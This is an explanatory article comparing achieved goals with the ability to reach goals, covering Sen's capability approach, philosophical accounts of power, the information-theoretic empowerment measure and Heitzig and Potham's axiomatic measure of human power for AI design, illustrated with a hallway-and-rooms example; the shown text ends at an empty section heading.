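# Empowerment and human power: measuring the ability to reach goals, as against goals already achieved

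## What is the difference between achieving a goal and being able to achieve one?

Empowerment and human power measure what someone could bring about from their present situation, whether or not they go on to do it. Economists, political philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have each built measures of this kind. All of these measures distinguish having got what one wants from being in a position to get it or something else. Writers call the first an achieved goal and the second ability, capability or power. The two often occur together, so people readily take one as a sign of the other, but either can occur without the other.

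AI designers face this distinction when they decide what a machine should pursue on people's behalf. In one long-standing proposal, the assistance game, the machine learns what a person wants and helps them get it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a system that protects and widens what people are able to attain, without forming any belief about what any of them currently wants. The two proposals are hard to compare without a precise account of how their aims differ.

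### A hallway with four rooms

Four rooms, A, B, C and D, open off a hallway, and a person wants to be in A. The person could be in one of three situations. In the hallway case, the person is standing in the hallway and every door is open. In the open-room case, the person is already in A and every door is open. In the locked-room case, the person is in A, but someone has locked the door from outside and will not come back to open it.

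| Case | Is the person in A? | Rooms the person could choose to be in |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | No (0) | A, B, C, D |
| Open room | Yes (1) | A, B, C, D |
| Locked room | Yes (1) | A |

The scores of 0, 1 and 1 correctly measure whether each person has what they want, but they are a poor guide to anything else about these people. The person in the locked room can only stay there, yet scores the same as someone who could be in D a minute from now.

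We can state this precisely using decision processes, the standard mathematical models of acting step by step under uncertainty. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the person is and whether the lock is on. So "in A, unlocked" and "in A, locked" are different states. An action is something the person can do in a state. From the hallway, they can enter any room or stay put. From an open room, they can stay or step back into the hallway. From the locked room, they can push at the door, but they remain in the room. Each action leads to later states with certain probabilities. If B's door jams one time in five, a person who heads for B from the hallway ends up in B with probability 0.8 and stays in the hallway with probability 0.2.

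A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or probabilities over several actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states that results, such as A, hallway, B.

Heitzig and Potham use about the simplest definition of a goal available, the set of states in which it counts as attained. The goal "be in A" is then a set with two members, the locked state and the unlocked one. Checking whether the goal holds means checking whether the present state belongs to this set. Both states do, so the two occupants of A get the same score.

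How people act depends on their goals, so a model of a person needs a goal-conditioned policy, which has one rule of action for each goal the person might have. For example, someone in room A who wants to be in room B crosses the hallway, enters B and stays there, but sits still if they want to be in A.

The last term is discounting, which makes a goal count for less the later it is reached. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, a goal that the person is certain to reach in one step counts as 0.9, and in two steps as 0.81. Heitzig and Potham justify discounting on the grounds that goals can become irrelevant with time. They also assume, for convenience, a finite world in which no state ever recurs. This assumption can hold even for a person who wanders in and out of A all afternoon, if each state includes the time and the process ends at a fixed hour.

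### One history and many possible ones

Whether a person has achieved a goal depends only on the trajectory that took place. The goal is a set of states *g*, and the states so far are *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ. The goal holds now if *s*ₜ is in *g*, and the person has achieved it at some time if any of those states is in *g*. Neither condition involves probabilities, policies or other goals.

Ability is a conditional claim. For a state *s* and a goal *g* one can write it as

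ability(*s*, *g*) = Pr(the trajectory is at some point in *g*, given that the person starts in *s* and pursues *g*).

There is one such number for every goal the person might hold, so somebody has to settle on a set of candidate goals before speaking of a person's ability overall. If an arrival after *T* steps counts as γ to the power *T*, the number becomes what Heitzig and Potham call goal-attainment capability, a discounted probability of attaining the goal. (Whether a goal that already holds should count in full is a separate difficulty.)

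The "if" in that conditional is usually false. The person in the open room doesn't want to be in B and will not go there, so the claim that they could depends on a trajectory that never happens. In *Power*, the sociologist Lukes (2005) says that whether an agent can bring about an outcome is a clear-cut question, but that any answer is fallible until the agent succeeds, because it depends on conjectures about what would happen if some factors stayed constant and others varied. Measuring ability therefore involves choosing which factors to hold constant. For example, a person in a room with an open door may still be unable to leave because a guard would stop them.

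A person may be able to achieve each of two goals without being able to achieve both. The person in the hallway could be in A or B at noon, but not in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She can take a job that feeds the family, or she can stay at home and give her children the care they need. Listing these options separately would hide the most important fact about her position, which is that she cannot do both.

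### Functionings and capabilities

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gave the distinction its most influential form. From his 1979 lectures *Equality of What?* onwards, he argued for judging how people fare by what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by the resources they hold or how satisfied they are, as was habitual in welfare economics and political philosophy. In his terms, a functioning is a state or activity that a person has achieved, such as being well nourished or educated, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of someone who could get to work on foot, by bicycle or by bus, and takes the bus. The bus ride is the functioning, and the range of ways to travel belongs to the capability set.

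"Real" in that definition means that a person has both the permission and the means to act. If a woman has the legal right to vote and nobody would stop her, but she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station without a car, she has a formal freedom but lacks the capability. A woman who lives next door to the polling station also lacks the capability if her country bars women from voting. A woman who is able to vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

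Sen's best-known illustration compares two people who are not eating. One is fasting and the other is starving for lack of food. Their bodies may be in the same condition, so a measure of nutrition alone might not distinguish them. But the person who is fasting could eat. Sen thinks any assessment of how the two are faring should include this difference, because having valuable options matters even when people don't use them. The same difference separates someone who stays in an open room from someone in a locked one.

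Sen also proposed a way to include the difference in the achievement itself. His "refined functionings" describe what a person does together with the alternatives they had, so fasting is "choosing to starve when one does have other options". Similarly, in the hallway example, if the goal set contains only "in A, unlocked", the locked-room case scores 0 and the check of achieved goals detects the lock. However, this works only for freedoms that someone thought to include in the goal beforehand, and it records that the door is unlocked but not how much can be reached through it.

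Heitzig and Potham credit Sen, but their measure covers a wider range of goals than his definition does. Sen's definition, which Crooked Timber's *The helicopter view* (2014) quotes, concerns a person's ability to do the things that the person "has reason to value doing or being". He wanted public discussion to settle which things those are, and he denied that one could measure freedom by simply counting options. Heitzig and Potham want a number that a machine can compute from a model of the world, so they consider the ability to bring about any condition a human might desire.

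Some capability theorists support such neutrality. Researchers studying domestic violence need to ask whether husbands are able to commit it, and they couldn't if the definition of a capability included only valuable ones. But value judgements seem hard to avoid when assessing how much power a person has overall. Lukes observes that he has the power to move air when he speaks, and that a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, even if the other judge can impose a wider range of lesser sentences. In his view, comparing people's overall power always involves deciding which outcomes count for more. Anyone designing a formal measure still makes that decision when choosing the candidate goals.

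### Having a power and using it

Philosophers of power have drawn much the same distinction. Anthony Kenny, following Aristotle, described many human powers as two-way, meaning that a rational agent who has every external condition for doing something may still decline to do it. Fire, by contrast, burns dry wood whenever the conditions are right. (Some human powers are not two-way. A person who hears a sentence in a language they know cannot choose whether to understand it.) If an agent can decline, a power can exist without being exercised. Treating a power as the same thing as its exercise is called the exercise fallacy, a name associated with Kenny and Peter Morriss. In the hallway example, the fallacy would be to conclude that the person in the open room cannot go to B just because they never have.

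David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous". *Hume's Uses of the Power/Exercise Distinction* (2016) recounts how he then ran into trouble, because a decent account of human passions and motives seems to need a very similar distinction. People plan around what they and others could do, and much of what they fear never happens.

A related error is the vehicle fallacy, which equates power with the resources behind it. Lukes cites Vietnam and postwar Iraq to show that military superiority is not the same as power. Sen gives the example of a bicycle, which provides transport to most people but not to a person without legs. The political scientist Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that this is always a fallacy. He argues that resources can serve as the measure of power if they are measured relationally, so that the power of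 a sum of money depends on how much everyone else has. His argument is about how best to calculate ability, and does not change the distinction between ability and achievement.

Morriss also distinguished two senses of being able to do something, and anyone who wants to measure ability has to decide how to treat them. The person in the locked room can still walk and knows the way to B, so in one sense they are still able to walk there. Morriss kept the word "ability" for this sense, which covers what a person can do across a range of standard conditions. He used "ableness" for what they can do here and now, with the door locked. Lukes finds these words artificial and prefers "context-transcending" and "context-bound". The formula above measures the context-bound kind, since it starts from the present state, including the lock. Sen's capabilities also depend on circumstances, because in his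 account health, roads, climate and social norms all help determine what a person can do with what they have.

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck from power, a distinction that *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) examines at length. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount that trying adds to that probability. In his account, an actor has more power the more opposition they could overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful. Similarly, the person in the locked room owes their continued success entirely to luck, because trying adds nothing to it.

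Dowding extended this to groups whom the structure of society reliably favours, such as capitalists, his main example, and called them systematically lucky. His test was that a powerful group will respond when someone challenges its interests, while a merely lucky one will be unable to. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain governments simply by carrying on business as usual, because elections turn on the state of the economy, and that an advantage which keeps recurring cannot be put down to chance. Lukes also argues that a person has *greater* power when others anticipate their wishes so well that the person need not act, as when journalists under an authoritarian regime censor themselves. These are good objections to calling capitalists merely lucky, but weaker objections to Dowding's test. It still looks right to test anybody whose wishes others reliably meet by finding out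 what would happen if the two sides wanted different things.

So far "power" has meant power to do things, but much political writing concerns power over people. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes the two in the case of AI. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power-over is, roughly, being able to get others to do what they otherwise would not. It exists whether or not anyone uses it, so whoever holds the key to A has power over the occupant even before turning it. A measure of power-to can reflect this indirectly. If the key-holder is modelled as locking the door whenever the occupant heads for B, the occupant's ability to reach B is close to nil even while the door is open. If the key-holder would never lock it, the occupant's ability is intact, but some philosophers would still say there is something wrong with depending on another's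 goodwill.

### Wanting only what one can get

The person locked in A might instead have wanted to be in B. On the first day, the measure of achieved goals would be 0. If the person stopped thinking about B over the following months and grew fond of A, the measure would rise to 1, even though the door was still locked.

Sen called preferences that form in this way adaptive. His examples were beggars, landless labourers living at the edge of subsistence, overworked domestic servants and housewives reconciled to subjugation, all in much harsher circumstances than a pleasant room. He wrote in 1985 that such people tend to come to terms with their predicament because they have to endure it, and that anyone who measures happiness or the fulfilment of desires then overlooks their deprivation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of people who are very sick but believe, and say,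 that their health is fine.

Other people can produce the same effect as hardship. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) describe what Lukes calls the third dimension of power, which is influencing people's desires, beliefs and judgements in ways that work against their interests. The people influenced do not object, so there is no conflict to observe. Researchers have to infer the power from the claim that, without it, these people would have thought and acted differently, in line with their "real" interests. Critics have understandably attacked the notion of "real" interests as unempirical or arrogantly paternalist, since it lets an outsider tell someone content in A that they really want B.

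A measure of ability avoids part of this disagreement, because we can establish that the occupant cannot reach B even if we don't know whether they want to. It also allows for the fact that people are often content without being resigned. Someone who tried all four rooms and settled in A has nothing wrong with them, and differs from the resigned prisoner in that their door is unlocked.

However, the problem can return through the list of candidate goals. If the list comes from asking people what they want, those who have adapted will leave off whatever they gave up on. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving possible goals from what large language models encode about human goals in general. This makes the list depend less on what any one person has given up on, but it would presumably still reflect what whole populations have learned not to hope for. They also require every state of the world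 to belong to at least one candidate goal, but this requirement is weak because a single goal containing all states would satisfy it.

### The case for looking at results

A person can starve next to an open kitchen, because being able to get food doesn't help someone who never gets it. People leave abilities unused for many reasons besides free choice. They may not know the kitchen is there, be afraid to go in, or keep putting it off. A realistic model of behaviour would count some of these cases as reduced ability, because it would predict that the person often fails to reach the kitchen even when food is their goal. The other cases would not count as reduced ability, even though the person would be just as hungry.

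Capability theorists disagree about this. Sen and Nussbaum prefer capabilities mainly because they do not want to impose one picture of a good life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the strength of that argument depends on how bad one thinks paternalism is. The argument also assumes that people can choose. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot, and hardly anyone thinks it is enough to give them the opportunity to be well fed, because people owe them the food itself.

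Another argument for measuring results is that some abilities depend on what other people do. Two spouses may each be able to take a demanding job, provided that the other stays at home with the children. Both have the capability, but at most one will exercise it. Similarly, if two people are in the hallway and room A holds only one, each could enter if the other kept out, so assessing them separately would credit both with access. Looking at who actually ends up in A, year after year, shows whether it is always the same person, which the separate assessments miss. For this reason, some theorists want to examine capabilities and achievements together.

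According to Morriss, as Hayward and Lukes report him, people need to know about power, and not only about results, for three kinds of purpose. For practical purposes, they need to know what they and others could do. In Barry's example, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. For moral purposes, they need to know whom to hold responsible, and it is hard to blame a bystander for failing to prevent what they had no power to prevent. To judge a society, they need to know how far its citizens can meet their own needs and wants. A list of achievements is not enough for any of these purposes, though an inquiry may have to start with one.

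It may have to start there because achievements are almost always easier to observe, as Sen granted. Anyone can look into A and see whether the person is in it. Judging whether they could be in B requires a model of the doors, the person and everyone else who might interfere, and that model may be wrong. Results are also often the best evidence of ability. One voter who stays home on election day may not care to vote. But if nobody from her village has ever voted, even though the villagers differ about most things and some care a great deal about politics, the more likely explanation is the 200 kilometres.

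## How does empowerment measure influence without naming any goal?

Empowerment measures how much an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) could influence what it later perceives, whatever it wants. Measuring ability goal by goal requires a list of candidate goals, and choosing them involves value judgements, but empowerment needs no such list. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 in two short papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

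Klyubin and colleagues wanted an alternative to ordinary utility functions, which designers have to build and adjust for each task. They noticed that the very different things living creatures strive for tend to give them more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and can reach more places, a chimpanzee of high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. Reversi players similarly prefer positions that leave them more moves, which they call mobility. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that evolution might have given animals a general drive towards such positions, because a small population learns slowly if it learns only from deaths. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) conceded that nobody had yet argued conclusively for this biological hypothesis, but the measure can be useful even if the hypothesis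 is false.

Counting moves, as in Reversi, is too crude for most situations, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. The person in the locked room can push the door, kick it or rattle the handle, but will still be in room A afterwards.

### From uncertainty to channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues based empowerment on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal, noise may alter it, and a receiver tries to work out what was sent. They treated the agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor reading as the signal received. If an observer could work out the action from the reading, the agent's choice made a perceptible difference.

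The formula starts from entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. If *Y* is the later reading and *p*(*y*) the probability of each possible value, then

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

Four equally likely rooms give 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain gives 0. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action *X*. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

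*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose a person in the hallway picks one of the four rooms at random and every door works. The uncertainty about where they end up is 2 bits, and knowing their choice removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If a lottery instead assigns them a room whatever they do, the uncertainty is still 2 bits, but knowing their action removes none of it, so the mutual information is 0. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) stresses that variety from randomness in the surroundings does not count as the agent's influence.

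Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. A person who always goes to A scores 0, even with every door open, because nobody was uncertain about the outcome in the first place. To remove this dependence, Klyubin and colleagues took the highest value that any probability distribution over actions could give. For a starting state *s*,

empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*x*) of *I*(*X*; *Y* | *s*).

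Shannon called this maximum the channel capacity. It depends only on how likely each action is to lead to each reading, so it is determined by the doors and locks rather than the person's habits.

Those probabilities have to describe what actions cause. Suppose a prisoner pushes at the door only after hearing the guard unlock it. In a record of events, pushing and leaving would always go together, although pushing at any other time would achieve nothing. Salge and colleagues therefore require the probabilities that would result if someone intervened and set the action. A record of behaviour can provide these only if one can rule out common causes such as the guard.

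### Counting distinguishable outcomes

In a deterministic world each action has exactly one result, so *H*(*Y* | *X*) is 0 and empowerment is the maximum of *H*(*Y*). Entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and distinguish.

The three cases from the hallway example show the result. Counting the hallway, there are five places where the person could end up.

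| Case | Empowerment over one step | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Open room | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Locked room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When outcomes are noisy, empowerment need not be the logarithm of a whole number. If B's door jams one time in five, the one-step empowerment of the person in the hallway falls from 2.32 to 2.18 bits, as if they had about 4.5 places to choose from instead of 5. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) therefore describes empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states the agent can bring about.

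They also give an example that shows why the maximum matters. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly at random, it nearly always ends up in the first state, so there is little uncertainty for its choice to explain. The mutual information is about 0.05 nats, or 0.056 by direct calculation. (Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the agent instead chooses the hundredth action half the time, the two states are equally likely and the mutual information rises to its maximum, the capacity, which is log 2 (about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit). The 98 redundant actions don't change the capacity because they don't let the agent reach any more states.

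The same problem gets worse over longer periods. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap the agent cannot leave. From one of the other states, the two actions lead to different places, so the agent has two effective outcomes over one step. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and many of them end in the trap. If the agent chooses uniformly among them, the effective number of outcomes falls to 1.14, but the number corresponding to the capacity stays at 2, because an agent that avoids the trap can still choose between two outcomes.

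### The maximising distribution as a scoring device

Klyubin and colleagues wrote that the distribution that achieves the maximum describes the actions an agent "should follow" if it wants to put as much information as possible into its own sensor. Hardly anyone wants that, so the distribution is neither a forecast nor advice. In the version of the hallway with the jamming door, it gives each of the reliable rooms a probability of about 22 per cent, staying put 19 per cent and the unreliable room B 15 per cent, but a person who wants to be in B will try B's door every time.

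Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state". The goal-conditioned policy in Heitzig and Potham's measure, by contrast, is meant to model what a person would do. Even an agent built to seek empowerment does not follow the maximising distribution. As Salge and colleagues explain, it uses the distribution to calculate how much it could do from each state, then moves towards the states with the highest scores.

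### Which outcomes count as different?

Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The outcomes are the same if only the visible page matters, but different if the feeling in the hands matters too. Their rule is to count whatever the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

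They showed how much this choice affects empowerment using an agent on an infinite square grid. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay still, so in *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells. For five steps, that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. They then added a box. An immovable box blocks some paths, which lowers empowerment close to it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position is a separate outcome. If the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

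So the designer has to use judgement in choosing the sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has an explicit term in its formula that selects which parts of the future state count. Choosing this term takes less judgement than listing goals, because the designer decides only which differences matter, not which outcomes are better. But the choice still matters a great deal when the agent is a person. A sensor that records only where people are would give a high score to someone who can travel anywhere but has no say over their work, their money or the company they keep.

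In continuous worlds, researchers must decide how precisely to distinguish outcomes. If every slightly different push leads to a slightly different position, and the sensor is perfect, every action has its own outcome and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to their simulations, which sets how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

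### How far ahead to look

The designer also chooses the horizon, the number of steps between the start of the actions and the reading. Over one step, an agent in a tiny room with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. Klyubin and colleagues computed the scores for every position in a maze of 100 cells. The scores ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits over one step. Over ten steps, they ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so the worst-placed agent could reach about 23 cells and the best-placed about 85.

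A very long horizon is no better, because in 100 steps the agent could reach any of the maze's 100 cells from any other. Every position would score log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, and the measure could no longer rank them. In the table above, the hallway and the open room already score the same after two steps. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since a being that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer any position.

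At intermediate horizons, empowerment often singles out useful places although nobody has specified a use. In the maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be those with a short average distance to all the other cells. Jung and colleagues found something similar in a standard test problem in which a taxi on a small grid has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Three-step empowerment rose around the place where the passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. These are the subgoals of the task, which nobody had put into the calculation. (Part of the rise at the destination comes from the simulator, which moves the taxi back to the centre after a delivery and so gives it a new place to reach.)

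Salge and colleagues say that nobody knows in general when such a local score is a good guide to the wider world. It cannot be a good guide if the world changes just beyond the time horizon. For example, a score calculated over the next hour is not affected by whether someone will lock a door tomorrow.

### Acting with and without feedback

The original definition, called open-loop empowerment, assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without looking. It can seriously underrate anyone who can react. Suppose two levers open rooms A and B, a coin toss decides which lever opens which room, and a light then shows the result. A person who has to choose a lever before the toss has no influence over which room opens, so their open-loop empowerment is 0. If they can see the light before choosing, they can open whichever room they like, and their empowerment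 is 1 bit.

Closed-loop versions allow each action to depend on what has happened so far. For these, researchers replace mutual information with directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next reading, given the earlier readings:

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = Σₜ *I*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ ; *Y*ₜ | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₜ₋₁).

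With the levers, the first term is 0 because nothing the person does affects the toss. The second is 1 bit because, once the light is on, the choice of lever determines which room opens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form for people, who watch what happens as they act, and point out that it never gives a lower score than the open-loop form. Part of the increase can come from their scoring the whole trajectory rather than just where it ends.

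It is less clear how much feedback matters in practice. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios and to require far more computation. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), Tiomkin and two of that group, Salge and Polani, develop a version that accounts for feedback. They report that it handles noise better in delicate situations and lets solutions to deterministic problems carry over to noisy and sometimes adversarial ones. Feedback probably matters at least as much for people, who usually adjust their plans as they go.

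### Computing the capacity

In a deterministic world, counting outcomes is enough. With noise, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the maximising distribution by repeated correction:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. For each action, calculate *d*, which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average over all actions. In symbols, *d*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)], with natural logarithms.
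3. Multiply each action's probability by exp(*d*), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate of the capacity, which is the average of *d*, stops changing.

The example with 100 actions needs only one round. At the start, the hundredth action and the state it leads to each have a probability of 0.01, so exp(*d*) is 100, and multiplying it by the action's probability gives 1. The other 99 actions have a combined probability of 0.99 and an exp(*d*) of 1/0.99, so their product is also 1. After rescaling, the hundredth action has half of the probability and the others share the rest. Most problems take many rounds, but *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the problem is concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

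Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous worlds, the work in each round grows with the square of that number, from about 10 million comparisons for five steps to 95 trillion for ten. Each comparison involves many random samples, and the whole calculation has to be repeated for every state. Jung and colleagues mostly used horizons of three or five steps.

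Salge and colleagues describe a way to reduce computation in which the program keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to the score, then extends those from where they end. For physical systems, *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses a Gaussian approximation and finds the capacity by water-filling, which spreads a limited amount of control effort over the directions in which actions have most effect relative to the noise. Closed-loop capacity needs a sequential version of Blahut–Arimoto, which *Directed Information* (2026) sets out. All of these methods need a model of what actions lead to, or enough samples to estimate one. This is manageable for a robot arm or a maze, but nobody has such a model for a person's life over the coming year.

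### Wanting, knowing how and having

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignored whether an outcome is useful. They imagine an animal that lives in total darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment, and eyes took energy to maintain, the animal would gradually lose its eyes. If it could produce a flash of light, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were "useful". Four rooms that contain food, water, a bed and medicine add as much to a person's empowerment as four empty rooms in different shades of grey. Because of this neutrality, the measure applies to a bacterium as well as to a person. It also means that a person can have a high score and still be unable to reach anything they want, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove. This matters to researchers who train AI assistants to raise people's empowerment.

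The measure also leaves out know-how. Suppose that the 100 actions are 100 keys, only one of which opens the door, and that the person has time to try one. The capacity is 1 bit whether or not they know which key fits, because the maximum is taken over all distributions of actions, including the one that favours the right key. For a person who has to guess, the figure of 0.056 nats seems closer to the truth. Salge and colleagues describe a "context-free" variant, which first averages over everything the agent doesn't know about its situation. If the person has no idea which key fits, every key has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of opening the door, and the variant gives 0. But the usual formula starts from the actual state of the world, including the lock, and it also gives 1 bit for someone who would fumble the right key or never think of trying the door.

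The score also does not depend on whether the agent has achieved anything, because it is calculated only from what the agent could bring about from its present state. If a person spent years trying to get into room A and is now sitting there happily with the door open, their one-step empowerment is 1 bit, and it would rise to 2.32 bits if they went back into the hallway. An agent that maximised its own one-step empowerment would therefore leave. Salge and colleagues accept that this limits the measure's uses, since a program that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants unless that state is highly empowered.

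## How does human power measure the range of goals a person could reach?

Human power measures how many goals a person could attain, and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham designed it because empowerment has no clear connection with attaining goals, which they consider central to power. They first calculate the person's goal-attainment capability, *C*, for each candidate goal, which is the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it. They then combine the capabilities for all the candidate goals into a single number, *I*, which is the person's human power in bits.

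Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should satisfy. Where the axioms leave something open, Heitzig and Potham explain their choice. The list of goals is a separate input, and much of the result depends on it.

### Goals, and people who make mistakes

Some human aims don't seem to fit the definition of a goal as a set of states. "Never enter the room" and "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" depend on a sequence of events, so the present state alone isn't enough to tell whether the person has met them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that such aims become sets of states if each state includes the history that led to it. This works in principle, but the number of states then grows very quickly.

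The calculation also needs a model of the person, given as a goal-conditioned policy. Heitzig and Potham allow any such model and sketch one in an appendix. In the sketch, the person sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise they estimate how well each action would serve the goal, and choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated value). If β is 0, they choose at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they choose the action they think best, and β can change with the situation. Their estimates can be wrong because they depend on beliefs about what other people will do.

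The AI runs the model once for each candidate goal, keeping its own behaviour the same, and averages over the goals that other people might have.

### The capability to reach one goal

The capability follows from a rule with three cases:

- If the present state *s* is in the goal *g*, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1.
- If *s* is not in *g* and the process has ended, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × the expected value of *C*(*s*′, *g*), where *s*′ is the next state.

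The calculation works backwards from the end. Suppose the person in the hallway wants to be in B, whose door jams one time in five, and γ is 0.9. With time for only one attempt, the capability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With time for two, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the person with one more attempt, where the capability is 0.72. The capability with two attempts is therefore 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.72), or about 0.85.

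Six axioms lead to a rule of this general kind. They require that capability depend only on how probable the trajectories are. It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. It is 1 when the goal holds and less than 1 before then. Before the goal holds, capability depends only on how capable the person will be after the next step, and it rises continuously as those later capabilities rise.

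The remaining axiom, independence, applies when two situations could lead to the same next state with the same probability. How good that shared state is must not affect which situation gives more capability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a similar axiom in their theory of expected utility, and here it similarly requires capability to come from some kind of average over the possible next states.

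The axioms do not settle what to average. One could average the squares of the later capabilities, take the square root and multiply by γ. With γ at 0.9, an even chance of reaching the goal at the next step would then count as 0.64, instead of the 0.45 that the rule above gives. Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms to exclude such alternatives, but thought that some of these axioms would be hard to defend and others would need complicated notation. They found it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" and took the simplest form. The most intuitive feature of *C*, that it is a discounted probability, is therefore their choice and does not follow from the axioms.

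### Adding up the goals

Human power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the capabilities, each raised to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ, where the sum runs over all candidate goals *g*.

The sum comes from four axioms. First, power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. Second, power rises continuously with each capability. Third, if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them gives more power. Fourth, adding a goal that the person cannot reach does not change the person's power. Any measure that satisfies all four must transform each capability in the same way and add up the results, and it may then transform the total.

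The first of two further axioms is a preference for reliability. If a person becomes less able to reach the harder of two goals, and more able by the same amount to reach the easier one, their power must rise. This rules out adding up the plain capabilities, since the total would not change. The second axiom is that multiplying every capability by the same factor, as an equal delay to every goal would, must not change the ranking of situations. Together with the earlier axioms, these leave only *C*^ζ, where the exponent ζ can be any number greater than 1.

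The logarithm comes from an axiom about unrelated choices. Suppose a person can enter any of four rooms and tune a radio to either of two stations, and each goal is a combination of a room and a station. The eight combinations give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the sum of 2 bits from the rooms and 1 bit from the radio. Heitzig and Potham require power to add up in this way, and only a logarithm meets that requirement.

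A person who is sure of reaching any one of *k* goals without delay has log₂ *k* bits of power. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.9, each step of delay that affects all goals equally subtracts 0.30 bits. Conversely, if a person has *I* bits, the effective number of goals they could reach is 2 to the power *I*.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the measure. It had the same logarithm and exponent, but Heitzig and Potham called the choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" and had no axiom that required it. They also built into the formulas the assumption that people plan for the worst action the AI has not ruled out. They included this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it was realistic. In the 2026 version, the model of human behaviour is a separate input.

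### Predictability as well as choice

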